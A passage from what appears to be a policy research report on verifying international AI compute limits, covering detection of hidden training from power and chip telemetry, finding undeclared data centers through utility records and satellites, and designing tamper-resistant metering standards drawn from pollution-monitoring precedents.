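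A verifier could list the known rhythms in each site's power draw that don't come from training and ignore them, as gravitational-wave physicists do with interference from their own instruments. The verifier would need access to the site to identify these rhythms, and could no longer detect training at the frequencies it ignored. It should probably treat an alarm as a reason to ask the operator for an explanation rather than as proof of a violation.

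The rhythm of power draw also doesn't show how much computation a training run used. At a site declared to run only inference, detecting any large training run is enough to establish a violation. At a site allowed to train models below a threshold, the verifier would also need to know the run's size, and total energy only loosely limits how much computation could be hidden.

### Measurements closer to the chip

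Sensors near the chip provide much more evidence than the once-a-second rhythm. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took once-a-second readings from nine counters already available on Nvidia chips, such as power, temperature and memory use. They trained a classifier on about 1,400 runs across nine chip models, then alternated between disguising training and improving the classifier for five rounds. Overall accuracy was 98.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% when an evader had access to the previous version of the classifier and used a disguise that the new version had not been trained on. For disguised training on several chips at once, which is closer to how developers train large models, detection was 99.6% or higher.

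The operator's software reads out these counters, so the results only apply if the counters are tamper-proof and the chips can send the readings securely to the verifier. A 3% false-alarm rate would also be a problem at large sites, since 10,000 inference chips could produce 300 false alarms at any moment.

An external probe makes it unnecessary to trust the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings, even for language models that were not in the classifier's training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% for the hardest of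 four disguises, but adding a rule to detect the dip raised it to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Such fast sampling was unnecessary, since keeping only one reading in 256 barely affected the results. Recording length is a more important limitation, because every training recording contained at least one complete update. If a large run updates its model every six seconds, some five-second recordings will contain none, so a verifier would have to record for longer.

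*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a detector meant to flag when a chip was doing anything other than its declared work. The detector learned only from recordings of an H200's supply current while the chip generated text, read prompts or idled. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chip was training a model, including those from five kinds of disguised training. Over a full test day, it caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

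That false-alarm rate comes from a test in which the chip was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours. With so little inference, the data can't rule out several false alarms per hour when a chip is busy. The method also depends heavily on its reference recordings. When the recordings left out a declared type of work, the detector flagged that work constantly, so a verifier would notice the mistake. But if the recordings contained training, the detector could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. A verifier would therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly test the detector with known training. The recordings would also have to cover more than one session, because a detector using references from a single session flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

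| Study | Hardware | Readings per second | Result without adapting to disguises | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham | Simulated data center | 20 | 96–100% of runs detected | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of runs over a day |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia chip models, up to eight chips at once | 1 | 98.2% accuracy overall | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 10 million | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
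| Kimpson | One H200 | 200,000 | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | At least 99.9%, but the disguises did not adapt to the detector |

The rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different workloads and disguises. For a treaty, the number of devices each method needs may matter more. One meter could cover a whole building, while a site with 100,000 chips would need 100,000 probes, or at least enough to check a random sample.

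### Testing on real data centers

The facility-level results depend on how realistic the simulated power traces are. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements and found that it agreed qualitatively with public power traces, but they couldn't test it more precisely because measurements of whole facilities are proprietary. The inference model has weaker support because Kimpson, Baker and Graham built it from published descriptions of how AI servers schedule requests and have not compared it with measured power. If real inference is more rhythmic than the simulated inference, the false-alarm rate would be higher than 1%.

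Measurements from a single chip can't settle this. When one A100 trained a model alone, its power changed by only a few watts in each cycle, because it had no other chips to wait for. A proper test needs many chips training together behind an external meter. The researchers plan one but do not yet have the equipment. Utilities like Dominion already hold long recordings from real data centers. Running the detector on those would inexpensively show how often compliant sites trigger it, if the operators disclosed what their chips were doing at the time.

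## Can electricity records reveal undeclared data centers?

Electricity records could expose many undeclared data centers if the sites use grid power and the verifier can trust the records. Large sites are hard to hide even without these records, because satellites can photograph their cooling equipment. A small site with its own meter stands out because it uses a lot of electricity day and night. A small site that shares a larger business's meter is much harder to find, and a verifier might have to inspect thousands of businesses at random.

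### Finding large sites

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group finds large AI data centers from public information. Its researchers start with news reports, company announcements and other databases. They then search satellite images for three features that together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the buildings or on their roofs, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

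Large sites also create records before they open, because their diesel generators normally need an air quality permit and the utility has to plan for their demand. In November 2026, Sacramento's utility held a public meeting about its rules for large customers while it was considering two potential data centers, according to CBS News' *SMUD discusses policies for large data centers as two major electricity inquiries advance* (2026).

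Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting and measuring its cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha, it found seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Most estimates are less certain. About 80% should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power, so a site estimated at 100 MW probably has between 71 and 140 MW. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

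An error of 40% hardly matters when the aim is to find undeclared sites, because a 71 MW site breaks the rules as clearly as a 140 MW one. Coverage is a bigger problem. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably not secret, since Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and on the United States. But it also has trouble with some Amazon buildings that have no obvious cooling fans outside, and utility records would help with those.

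*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. This figure comes from a single image classifier, which found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below it. Smaller data centers can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container. A site near the limit, with 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, would still reach the European training threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and the American threshold of 10^26 in less than ten months.

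### Small sites with their own meters

A developer could also divide a training run among hundreds of small sites. In this kind of distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others occasionally rather than after every step.

Parshall examined whether American electricity records could reveal undeclared data centers. The smallest site in the analysis has 16 H100s, the most that one draft treaty would allow without registration. At 1 kW per chip, plus 60% for cooling, it draws about 26 kW, as much as some 20 average American households at 1.2 kW each. It would be conspicuous on a household meter and would probably need a second air conditioner running all year. Ruling out household meters leaves about 20 million commercial meters and one million industrial ones.

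A training site on its own commercial meter has two unusual features: a high average load and a high load factor.

load factor = average power ÷ peak power

Most businesses close at night, so their load factor (average power divided by peak power) is around 0.5, while a site that trains around the clock has one close to 1. About 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, but very few draw power that steadily. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same 0.8% applied to the roughly 490,000 American commercial buildings of that size, a verifier would have about 3,700 to check.

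The real number could be much higher, because the sample consists mostly of university and public buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten list several innocent businesses with steady loads, including cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories that never stop production. Cryptocurrency mines are a particular problem because they are also rooms full of computers. The United States has at least 137, with a combined capacity of about 10 GW, and an operator might try to pass off a training site as a mine.

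An operator could make its load look more ordinary by training only during business hours. Each chip would then do half as much computation, so the operator would need twice as many chips and sites to finish on time. Checking for steady loads would not require new equipment at most businesses, because about 85% of commercial meters already record electricity use every hour or 15 minutes.

### Comparing meters along the grid

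An operator that bypassed its meter would not appear in customer records at all. A utility can look for this kind of theft by energy balancing, which compares meters at successive levels of the network. A feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a neighborhood, must supply everything its customers use plus the energy lost as heat:

unmetered load = feeder supply − total of customer meters − estimated losses

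Suppose a feeder supplies 4,000 kW, the customer meters add up to 3,854 kW, and the expected losses are 120 kW. The remaining 26 kW could be a 16-chip site, but some of it could also be error in the estimated losses. In Britain, the uncertainty in annual losses is 0.15% to 0.3% of the electricity distributed, which on this feeder would be 6 to 12 kW.

Utilities can reduce this problem by looking for sudden changes, because a fixed error in the estimated losses is the same before and after a site switches on. Parshall tested this with data from the Caltech campus. At a meter carrying about 1 MW, ordinary equipment caused a jump of 30 to 53 kW about once a day, enough to hide a 26 kW site. Subtracting the readings of meters further down the network left typical fluctuations of only 3.6 to 5.3 kW, but the largest daily jumps were still 19 to 24 kW over one to two minutes, slightly less than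 the site's 26 kW.

The campus meters took a reading every second. The method may work less well on a utility feeder, which may have more than a thousand customer meters that report every 15 minutes or every hour, with clocks slightly out of sync. It would also miss any site that was already running when monitoring began, and any site that paid for its electricity, because that site's energy would appear in both the feeder reading and the customer total.

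Parshall also tried to detect the rhythm of training from outside the building. The detector found a 16-chip job at a building's main meter when the chips drew power from only one of the three supply wires, but mostly missed it when they used all three equally. The detector was set to allow about one false alarm a day on each line, which would produce six million a month across America's 200,000 feeders.

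### What utilities have already found

The Canadian utility BC Hydro used energy balancing against cannabis growers, who were stealing about 850 GWh a year by 2011. Parshall estimates that a typical grower used 20 to 32 kW for lighting alone, about as much as a 16-chip site. By December 2015, BC Hydro was comparing customers' smart-meter readings with measurements at 9,116 points on its grid, mostly from devices it already had. The utility reports that its smart-meter program as a whole cut theft by more than 80%. Energy balancing explains only part of that drop, because theft had been falling since 2012 and BC Hydro began connecting the grid devices to its theft detection only in October 2014.

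Utilities have found cryptocurrency mines in similar ways. Malaysia's national utility used spikes in demand and checks for tampering to find 14,489 premises where miners were stealing power between 2020 and 2025. In Chelan County, Washington, the utility had identified 28 unauthorized mines by March 2018 and shut down 19. Most of the Chelan miners paid for their electricity, so their mines are more like an undeclared training site than the Malaysian ones are.

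China's experience is less encouraging. In June 2021, as part of a national crackdown, Sichuan authorities ordered the closure of 26 cryptocurrency mining projects that the state grid company had flagged. According to Cambridge researchers, China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining appeared to drop almost to zero by August but was 22.3% in September. They concluded that many miners were operating in secret.

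In nearly all these cases, the utility was losing money or had a customer on the wrong tariff. An undeclared training site that paid the commercial rate would be a good customer, and the utility would have no reason to look for it unless a regulator asked.

### How many inspections a verifier would need

Energy balancing and checks for steady loads both work poorly if an operator puts its chips inside a larger business and uses that business's meter. Parshall assumes an operator could escape notice if its chips used less than 20% as much electricity as the host. A 16-chip site would therefore need a host that uses at least 128 kW on average, and about 235,000 American sites do.

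The verifier would then have to inspect possible hosts at random. Finding one site is enough to expose the run, so the number of inspections depends on how many sites the run needs:

inspections = H × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)]

H is the number of possible hosts, S is the number of hidden sites, and g is the desired chance of finding at least one hidden site. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 131 sites with 16 chips each, if they train for two years. For a 95% chance of finding one, the verifier must inspect 2.3% of the hosts, or about 5,300 over two years. Smaller runs are harder to find because they use fewer sites. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 13, so the verifier must inspect 21% of the same hosts for the same chance.

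| Training compute | 16-chip sites | 128-chip sites | 2,048-chip sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 24,112 a year (13 sites) | 8,239 (2 sites) | 329 (1 site) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,649 a year (131 sites) | 1,627 (18 sites) | 329 (1 site) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 267 a year (1,313 sites) | 181 (174 sites) | 77 (12 sites) |

Larger undeclared data centers take fewer inspections to find because few businesses use enough electricity to hide them. A 2,048-chip data center draws 3.3 MW, and fewer than a thousand American sites could hide a load that size.

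These figures assume that the chips run continuously at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. If the training used 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the operator would need about twice as many sites, and the inspections for a 10^26 run would fall to about 1,300 a year. But the figures also assume, in the verifier's favor, that it knows the size of the hidden sites, that each visit to the right business finds the chips, and that electricity records expose every site above the 20% limit. Parshall tested the last assumption with a simple check for a 20% rise in monthly electricity use that lasted six months. The check missed 17% to 26% of the sites that should have been noticeable, which would nearly double the number of inspections.

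| What changes | Inspections a year, 10^26 FLOP | Inspections a year, 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,649 | 24,112 |
| The verifier does not know the size of the sites | 6,748 | 39,966 |
| Half of the visits to the right business miss the chips | 5,297 | 48,224 |
| The electricity check misses some sites | About 5,000 | About 46,000 |
| Half of the visits fail and the check misses some sites | About 10,000 | About 92,000 |

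For comparison, the US workplace safety agency conducts about 30,000 inspections a year. The Spanish utility Endesa carried out 428,000 inspections for electricity fraud in 2024 and found 71,000 cases. Checking a meter is much quicker than searching a factory for servers, but a government could make tens of thousands of visits a year if it were willing to pay for them.

A verifier might be able to deter cheating with less than a 95% chance of detecting it. By Parshall's reasoning, an operator that would lose as much if caught as it would gain if successful should give up once the chance of detection reaches 50%. For a 10^25 run on 16-chip sites, a 50% chance would take about 6,100 inspections a year, compared with 24,000 for 95%. The operator would also have to trust everyone who knew about the chips, including technicians, electricians and people at 13 host businesses. A 10^26 run would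 involve 131 hosts, so an informant might well expose it before an inspector did.

### Privacy

A program in Sacramento shows how a search of electricity records can go wrong. For more than a decade, the city's utility helped police look for cannabis growers by searching the records of 650,000 customers, and it passed on more than 33,000 tips, according to the digital rights group EFF. The cutoff for suspicion fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 kWh by 2023, an average draw of only 3.8 kW. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that analysts at the utility admitted that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain high use.

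EFF and a law firm sued in September 2022 on behalf of an Asian American community organization and an individual. EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al* alleges that an analyst avoided searching a mostly white neighborhood and that a police official removed non-Asian names from one list. Techdirt's *Victory! Court Ends Dragnet Electricity Surveillance Program In Sacramento* reports that a county court has since ordered the program to end because it broke a California law that generally bars utilities from disclosing residents' electricity data.

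A search for AI chips could avoid most of this problem by leaving out homes. Even the smallest site in Parshall's study uses about seven times Sacramento's final cutoff, and American courts give businesses less protection against searches than they give households. Businesses would still have reason to object, because hourly electricity records can reveal when a factory is running and how busy it is. A verifier could ask utilities to run the check and hand over only the flagged addresses. But Sacramento's utility also handed over lists, so the law would need to specify the cutoff and limit what officials could do with the results.

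### Power and records outside the verifier's reach

Grid records miss electricity that a site generates itself. Before xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis had its full grid connection, the company ran 20 gas turbines without permits, according to ARI's *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure*. Outsiders learned of the turbines from flyovers commissioned by civil society groups. Colossus was never a secret, but a hidden 16-chip site would need only a small generator, which a flyover would be unlikely to reveal. If the generator burned gas from the public network, a verifier could look for the site in the gas company's records.

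More efficient chips also make small sites harder to find. The equivalent of 16 H100s draws about 18 kW instead of 26 with Nvidia's air-cooled B200 servers, and about 15 kW with a liquid-cooled model. Under the 20% rule, a host averaging 75 kW could hide a 15 kW site. Many more businesses use that much than use 128 kW, so the number of inspections would rise.

Untrustworthy records are a more basic problem. Parshall assumes that the verifier can rely on the data, which is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company's chips in its own country. But a state hiding its own data center could falsify the utility's records or refuse to share them. Foreign governments would then depend on satellites and intelligence, which work for very large sites such as Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that site's IT power at 170 MW, based on satellite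 images, company disclosures and information about Huawei's chips. However, Huawei did not try to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state did try to hide a data center, other countries could not rule out one with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

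## What makes a measurement standard hard to manipulate?

A measurement standard is hard to manipulate when it leaves few choices to anyone who benefits from a particular result. In a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, and independent engineers rechecked some readings. False reports of compliance with pollution limits fell by about 80%. Similar rules would make data center meters much harder to manipulate. At a 100 MW site, a good set of meters could reveal about 1.1 MW of unexplained power, but not what the servers were computing.

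Most of the evidence comes from air pollution, because researchers can often compare official readings with independent ones.

### Auditors chosen by the factory

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission a yearly audit. Each factory hired an auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits and reported to the state regulator. An auditor could lose its certification for a false report and could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, but a factory could always switch to a more lenient auditor. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, less than it cost to do one properly, so some auditors probably skipped readings.

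*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the existing audit system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

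Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in chimney smoke and that 73% emitted between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges rechecked, 59% of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance, and the new system cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors. The factories also reduced their pollution, especially the dirtiest ones.

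The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. Some false reporting also continued. Under the new system, 39% of particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

A regulator could look for a similar cluster of compute declarations just below 10^25 FLOP. Such a cluster would be weak evidence of cheating, because a developer can legally plan a training run to stay under the threshold and there are far fewer large models than factories.

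The Gujarat reform also relied on a regulator that wanted accurate readings. If a government were hiding its own training run, auditors it assigned would be no more independent than auditors the data center had hired. A treaty would need an outside body to assign and pay the auditors.

### Readings in local hands

China automated its air monitoring city by city, which gave local officials fewer chances to alter the results. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He et al., 2022) makes 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after the day of automation. The air itself was unlikely to change on that day, so a sudden jump in the readings suggests that the earlier ones were too low. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

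The American Economic Association reports that the estimated change was positive in more than 70% of cities and statistically significant in 33 of them. New instruments could account for part of the jump, but Greenstone and colleagues also found more underreporting in poorer cities, which new equipment alone would not easily explain.

A second set of instruments can expose problems even where local governments control the first. In *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs* (2021), Turiel and Kaufmann compared readings from official monitors in five large Chinese cities with those from monitors at US embassies and consulates and found statistically significant differences. An embassy can put a monitor on its own roof, whereas a verifier would need the operator's permission to install a meter inside a data center.

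### Schedules that polluters know in advance

Many American air monitors run only every third or sixth day, on a schedule that the US Environmental Protection Agency has published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of daily satellite observations to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days. Around monitors that ran every sixth day, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap grew to more than 7% when a county was close to breaking the federal limit, and almost vanished when its air had recently been good. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when a monitor closed.

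Local governments may have helped cause it. Officials in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking residents to pollute less on days when the monitors were running.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) made a similar comparison with later data. The result was inconclusive for one-in-six-day monitors, but pollution near one-in-three-day monitors was about 9% higher on days the monitors were off. Air was significantly worse on unmonitored days at 36% of part-time sites and 4% of daily ones. The analysis did not establish deliberate cheating at any site, but the inspectors recommended that EPA stop publishing the monitoring schedule, and EPA agreed.

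A secret schedule would not help if the people who run a monitor can switch it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether more than 1,300 American monitors tended to stop working on days when local governments expected bad air. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert.

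Part-time monitoring saved money because technicians had to collect and analyze each filter. EPA estimated that a site cost $21,000 in 1993 if it sampled every sixth day and $41,000 if it sampled every day. An electricity meter runs continuously anyway, so cost is no reason for a data center standard to allow part-time measurement, as the Green500's old rules did.

### How American power plants report every hour

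The closest existing model for a data center standard is probably Part 75, the federal rule for monitoring emissions from power plants. Under programs that cap total emissions, a plant must hold an allowance for every ton it emits, so a low reading saves it money. The rule dates from 1993 and covers fossil-fuel units that serve generators larger than 25 MW. EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) explains that plants must report emissions for every hour of operation.

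The plants own the monitors, so the rule requires frequent tests. Each day, the operator feeds the monitor gas of a known concentration, and the reading for sulfur dioxide (SO2) must be correct to within 5% of the monitor's reference scale. Each quarter, the operator repeats the test at three concentrations. Once or twice a year, testers measure the chimney gas with a separate reference method. A monitor that agrees with the reference method to within 7.5% needs this test only once a year, which saves the plant money. If a monitor fails a test or misses a deadline, its later readings don't count until it passes.

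The plant must then fill the gap with substitute values. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* gives the following rules for SO2.

| Share of hours with valid readings | Length of gap | Value the plant must report |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours before and after |
| 95% or more | Longer | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
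| 90–95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours before and after |
| 90–95% | Longer | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80–90% | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | Highest concentration the plant could produce |

An occasional monitor breakdown has little effect on a plant's reported emissions, but frequent outages make them higher than the actual emissions probably were. Plants with working pollution controls can report somewhat lower values while the monitor is down.

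EPA also compares readings that ought to agree. Every quarter, plants check the flow of gas up the chimney against the electricity they generate. At large units, the flow monitor fails if the ratio differs from its expected value by more than 10% or 15% on average, depending on the calculation. According to EPA's *Part 75 CEMS Desk Audit Guide* (2022), software runs thousands of checks on each submission, and analysts look for oddities such as values that repeat for long periods. They sometimes compare the data with what plants reported to the Energy Information Administration. EPA selects some plants for audit because of these checks and others at random. It also audits the companies that sell the calibration gas, since a mislabeled cylinder would make a faulty monitor look accurate.

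Part 75's bias correction would not transfer well to data centers. If the reference test finds that a monitor reads low, the plant must multiply its later readings by a correction factor, but a monitor that reads high gets no reduction. EPA's *Sources of Bias in the Data Acquisition and Handling System* (2015) calls the factor "a regulatory remedy, not a technical correction". A correction in one direction is enough for power plants because their operators always prefer low readings. A data center operator might want a low reading for its servers to hide computation, or a high one to improve its PUE.

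### Sealed meters and on-chip sensors

Electricity meters come in accuracy classes. A class 0.2 meter is accurate to within 0.2% over most of its working range, and a class 0.5 meter to within 0.5%. Large sites draw too much current for a meter to handle directly, so instrument transformers feed the meter a small, fixed fraction of the current and voltage. These transformers have accuracy classes too. If the meter, the current transformer and the voltage transformer are each off by 0.2% in the same direction, the reading is off by about 0.6%.

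Tampering can cause large errors even if nobody touches the meter. Suppose a current transformer turns 2,000 amps into 5, and the operator swaps it for one that turns 4,000 amps into 5. The meter will then record half the true energy. The verifier therefore has to seal the transformers and wiring as well as the meter. A numbered seal shows an inspector that someone has opened the box, though it can't prevent them from opening it. Technicians also need to test the whole installation against a reference meter from time to time, because components drift.

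Utility meters are trustworthy partly because the utility loses money if the meter reads low and the customer loses money if it reads high. This protection ends at the billing meter. The utility has no financial interest in how a data center divides its electricity between servers and cooling, so a verifier needs its own meters inside the building.

The sensors built into AI chips have none of these safeguards. Yang and colleagues found a 5% error, which is 35 watts for a chip drawing 700 watts, while Nvidia promised accuracy to within 5 watts in its documentation. The error probably comes from variation in the small resistors that the sensors use to measure current. Each chip's error was consistent, so its sensor can still show which of two programs uses more power on that chip.

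Timing caused larger errors, because the A100's sensor measures power during only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. Under a load that switched between high and low power every 100 milliseconds, repeated energy measurements varied by up to 30% (one standard deviation). Adding short delays, so that the sensor measured different parts of the cycle, cut the variation to below 5%. An operator would have no reason to add delays that made hidden work easier to detect.

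Software can also change what a reading means. On some Nvidia chips, the standard power reading was an average over one second until a 2023 driver update shortened the averaging period to a tenth of a second. A later update restored the one-second average. A verifier relying on these readings would have to approve every driver update.

### A metering standard for data centers

The table combines these lessons with those from PUE, the Green500 and emissions accounting.

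| Rule | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| The verifier fixes the site boundary and metering points, and approves any change | Operators could change their PUE by moving either one |
| The verifier owns and seals the meters and their transformers | Reported pollution in Chinese cities jumped after automation |
| Meters at each level must add up to the meter above | An operator could connect servers where no IT meter records them |
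| Meters record continuously, fast enough for any test of power patterns | Green500 participants chose when to measure, and polluters knew when monitors would run |
| Missing readings count against the operator | Some American air monitors stopped when officials expected bad air |
| An outside body assigns and pays the auditors, and others repeat some of their tests | Auditors in Gujarat reported what their clients wanted |
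| Tests look for readings that are too high as well as too low | Rules against understating PUE did little to stop operators overstating it |
| Operators divide energy between users by the jobs that ran | Emissions accounting lets companies divide electricity by contract |

The rule for missing readings needs to be stricter than the one in Part 75. A monitor with 95% availability can be off for 438 hours a year, and Part 75's SO2 rule fills gaps of up to 24 hours with the average of the hours on either side. A data center with one meter, a PUE of 1.2 and a steady load of 100 MW delivers 83 MW to its servers. Its operator could idle the chips for an hour before and after each gap and train during the gap. If idle servers draw 77% less power, as at Brookhaven, the substitute values would understate the site's use by about 28 GWh a year, enough for 4 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s. A data center standard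 should treat the site as running at full capacity from the first missing hour. To avoid penalizing operators for genuine breakdowns, it could require a second meter at each important point, as many large grid connections already have.

Whether to assume full capacity when a reading is missing depends on the calculation. Part 75 requires low substitute values for oxygen in estimates of how much fuel a plant burned, because less oxygen in the chimney gas implies more fuel. Similarly, to calculate an upper limit on computation, a verifier should replace a missing IT reading with a high value. But to check whether the meter readings add up, it should use a low value, because a high one could hide energy used by an unmetered row of servers.

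The operator also needs protection from a dishonest or mistaken verifier. Both sides could seal the meters, keep copies of digitally signed readings and attend the calibration tests. This would make it harder for the operator to dismiss an unwelcome result as the verifier's error.

### An energy balance for one site

Suppose the verifier applies these rules to the 100 MW site for 30 days. The IT equipment has class 0.5 meters and class 0.5 current transformers, which together could be 1% off. Nobody meters the losses in the power transformers and backup power system, so engineers calculate them from equipment tests, to within 10%.

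| | Energy (MWh) | Tolerance | Possible error (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 72,000 | 0.6% | 432 |
| IT equipment | 60,000 | 1% | 600 |
| Cooling | 8,400 | 1% | 84 |
| Lighting and offices | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| Calculated losses | 3,000 | 10% | 300 |

Like a utility looking for theft, the verifier subtracts the other four figures from the grid reading to find any unexplained energy. The example balances exactly, but real meters would leave a remainder. If the errors are independent, the verifier can combine them by adding their squares and taking the square root:

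√(432² + 600² + 84² + 6² + 300²) ≈ 800 MWh

**The smallest discrepancy this site's meters could detect is therefore about 800 MWh, or 1.1% of its energy.** That much energy could run about 1,100 H100s and their share of the servers at a steady 1.1 MW for the 30 days. Those chips could perform about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. If all the errors were in the same direction, an honest operator's site could show a discrepancy of 1,422 MWh, so a verifier should investigate an alarm before accusing anyone.

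Hidden servers that used exactly 800 MWh would trigger the alarm only about half the time, because meter errors are as likely to lower the measured total as to raise it. The verifier would nearly always detect twice that energy, an average load of 2.2 MW. Measuring for longer would not lower this limit if the meter errors were constant. In a year, 2.2 MW of H100s could perform 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times the European threshold. At a 1 GW site with the same percentage errors, the figure would be nearly three times the American threshold.

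Sensors with a 5% error would make the balance almost useless. If the IT readings came from the chips and all erred in the same direction, they could be off by 3,000 MWh, nearly four times the detection limit. Random errors would largely cancel across thousands of chips, but Yang and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed.

The verifier could find smaller loads by watching for changes in the unexplained energy, as a utility can on a feeder. If the unexplained energy stayed near 200 MWh for six months and then rose to 700 MWh, the rise would be worth investigating, even though 700 MWh is within the limit. Servers that were already running when the verifier installed the meters would not cause a change, so inspectors would have to find them by tracing the cables during installation.

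They would also have to trace them again later, because the balance can't detect a load on the wrong meter. Suppose the operator connects 3 MW of servers to the cooling supply. The cooling meter records an extra 2,160 MWh a month, the readings still add up, and the site's PUE rises from 1.20 to about 1.24, which is unremarkable. A check like Part 75's comparison of gas flow and electricity could help. Almost all the electricity that servers use becomes heat, so the verifier could compare the heat removed by the cooling system with the IT reading. However, 3 MW is only 3.6% of this site's IT load, and heat measurements are often off by a few percent.

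### What meters cannot fix

No arrangement of meters would reveal hidden training on declared servers, because the energy went where the operator said it did. Better meters also would not solve the problems of converting energy use into a count of operations, deciding which operations the law counts, or finding undeclared sites.

The standard also depends on people and institutions outside the metering system. An operator might bribe an initially independent auditor. A state could expel the inspectors, break the seals and accept whatever penalty followed. The verifier would know that the readings had stopped, but the response would be up to other governments.

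## What would metering add to other ways of verifying compute limits?

Metering would add an outside check on whether a site's chips were running and for how long. It would reveal little about what the chips computed, so the main verification proposals combine power data with other evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Five use power consumption to look for hidden data centers, and four use sensors outside the chips, which can include power meters, to check declared data centers. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations.

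### How the proposals use power data

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and external sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to verify compliance on its own, but power sensors can't do this without help. The verifier therefore repeats random segments of the declared work on trusted chips, to confirm that the operator did it. It then checks whether the confirmed work explains all the time the chips were running:

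chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares a training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, that run would take 4.5 million chip-hours, and the other 2.7 million could supply another 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. But an honest operator that reached only 31% utilisation would have needed all 7.2 million chip-hours for the declared run.

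This method requires much less of a meter than converting energy into operations does, because the meter only has to distinguish busy chips from idle ones. The H100 server at Brookhaven drew four times as much power during training as it did when idle. Utilisation is still the weak point. Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators reach the assumed utilisation, perhaps with compensation, so that honest operators can account for their chips.

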